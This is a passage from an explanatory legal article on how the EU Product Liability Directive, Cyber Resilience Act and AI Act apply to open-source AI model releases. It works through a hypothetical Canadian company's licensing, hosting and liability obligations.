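The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. Recital 14 describes this as software whose source code is "openly shared", so it is unclear, as under the Cyber Resilience Act, whether a weights-only release counts as open source. This makes little difference to a university that publishes a research model non-commercially, because the university hasn't placed a product on the market even if the weights don't count.

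The directive matters more to companies. Supplying open-source software is commercial if the supplier charges for it or requires personal data for purposes other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Merely uploading it to an open repository isn't commercial. The directive doesn't settle whether a company is acting commercially when it gives away a model to attract customers to its paid services.

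If a model's original release was non-commercial open source, a company that builds the model into a commercial product is liable for defects in the model, and the original developer isn't. Birch, the company in the GPL example that sells a fine-tuned model, could also be liable as a manufacturer if its fine-tuning was a substantial modification.

Licence disclaimers don't protect anyone from these claims, because the directive doesn't let contracts exclude or limit liability to an injured person. Courts can also order a company to disclose relevant evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. A developer that keeps its training data private may therefore have to show some of it to a court.

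### One release under all three laws

Suppose Cedar, a Canadian company, publishes a language model in January 2027. It uploads safetensors weights and Python inference code under Apache 2.0, with a description of the architecture and instructions for use, but no training code or data. Training took 10^24 operations, which is below the systemic-risk threshold. Cedar regularly updates the inference code, which other companies use in their products. It earns nothing from the release.

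| Law | Cedar's status | Cedar's duties |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Provider of a general-purpose model that qualifies for the exemption | Copyright policy; public summary of training content; cooperation with the authorities |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Probably a steward of the inference code; the weights are probably not software | Report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents from the start; have a cybersecurity policy and cooperate with the authorities from 11 December 2027 |
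| Product Liability Directive | Probably outside the directive, because the release is non-commercial and the weights alone may not be a product | None in advance; possible liability if a court finds that the release was commercial |

**If Cedar adds its training code and data,** its duties under the AI Act stay the same. It still has to publish a summary of the training content, even though anyone can now examine the data. Publishing the data may infringe copyright, because the EU's exception for text and data mining doesn't let developers republish the works they copied.

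Releasing the training code and data would remove the risk that a court treats them as the unpublished source of Cedar's weights under the Cyber Resilience Act. If Cedar maintains the training code and other companies use it commercially, Cedar may become its steward too. The release also makes it easier to show that the model is open source under the Product Liability Directive, but this doesn't help if Cedar supplied the model commercially. Injured people could also search the data for evidence without asking a court to order its disclosure.

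**If Cedar sells a hosted version,** the downloadable model can keep its AI Act exemption, since people can use it without paying. The exemption probably doesn't cover the hosted version if that version uses better weights that Cedar doesn't publish. A hosted chatbot is also an AI system, so Cedar must make sure users know they are dealing with AI and must mark the generated text in a machine-readable way. The AI Office alone supervises systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains.

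The Cyber Resilience Act wouldn't normally apply to the hosted version. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, explains that software isn't a product under the Act if it runs remotely and people only access it through a browser. If Cedar offered a phone app that depended on its servers, the app and the server software would together be a product, and Cedar would be its manufacturer.

Selling the hosted version separately probably wouldn't change the status of the free inference code. But Cedar could become the manufacturer of that code if it added a feature for buying access to the hosted model. The March draft has a similar example, a free open-source VPN app whose users can pay for extra servers.

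The Product Liability Directive covers hosted software, so Cedar would be the manufacturer of the paid version and liable for its defects. If the model gave a harmful answer to someone using Cedar's hosted chatbot, that person could bring a claim against Cedar. Someone who got the same answer from another company's chatbot built on the free download might have a claim only against that company.
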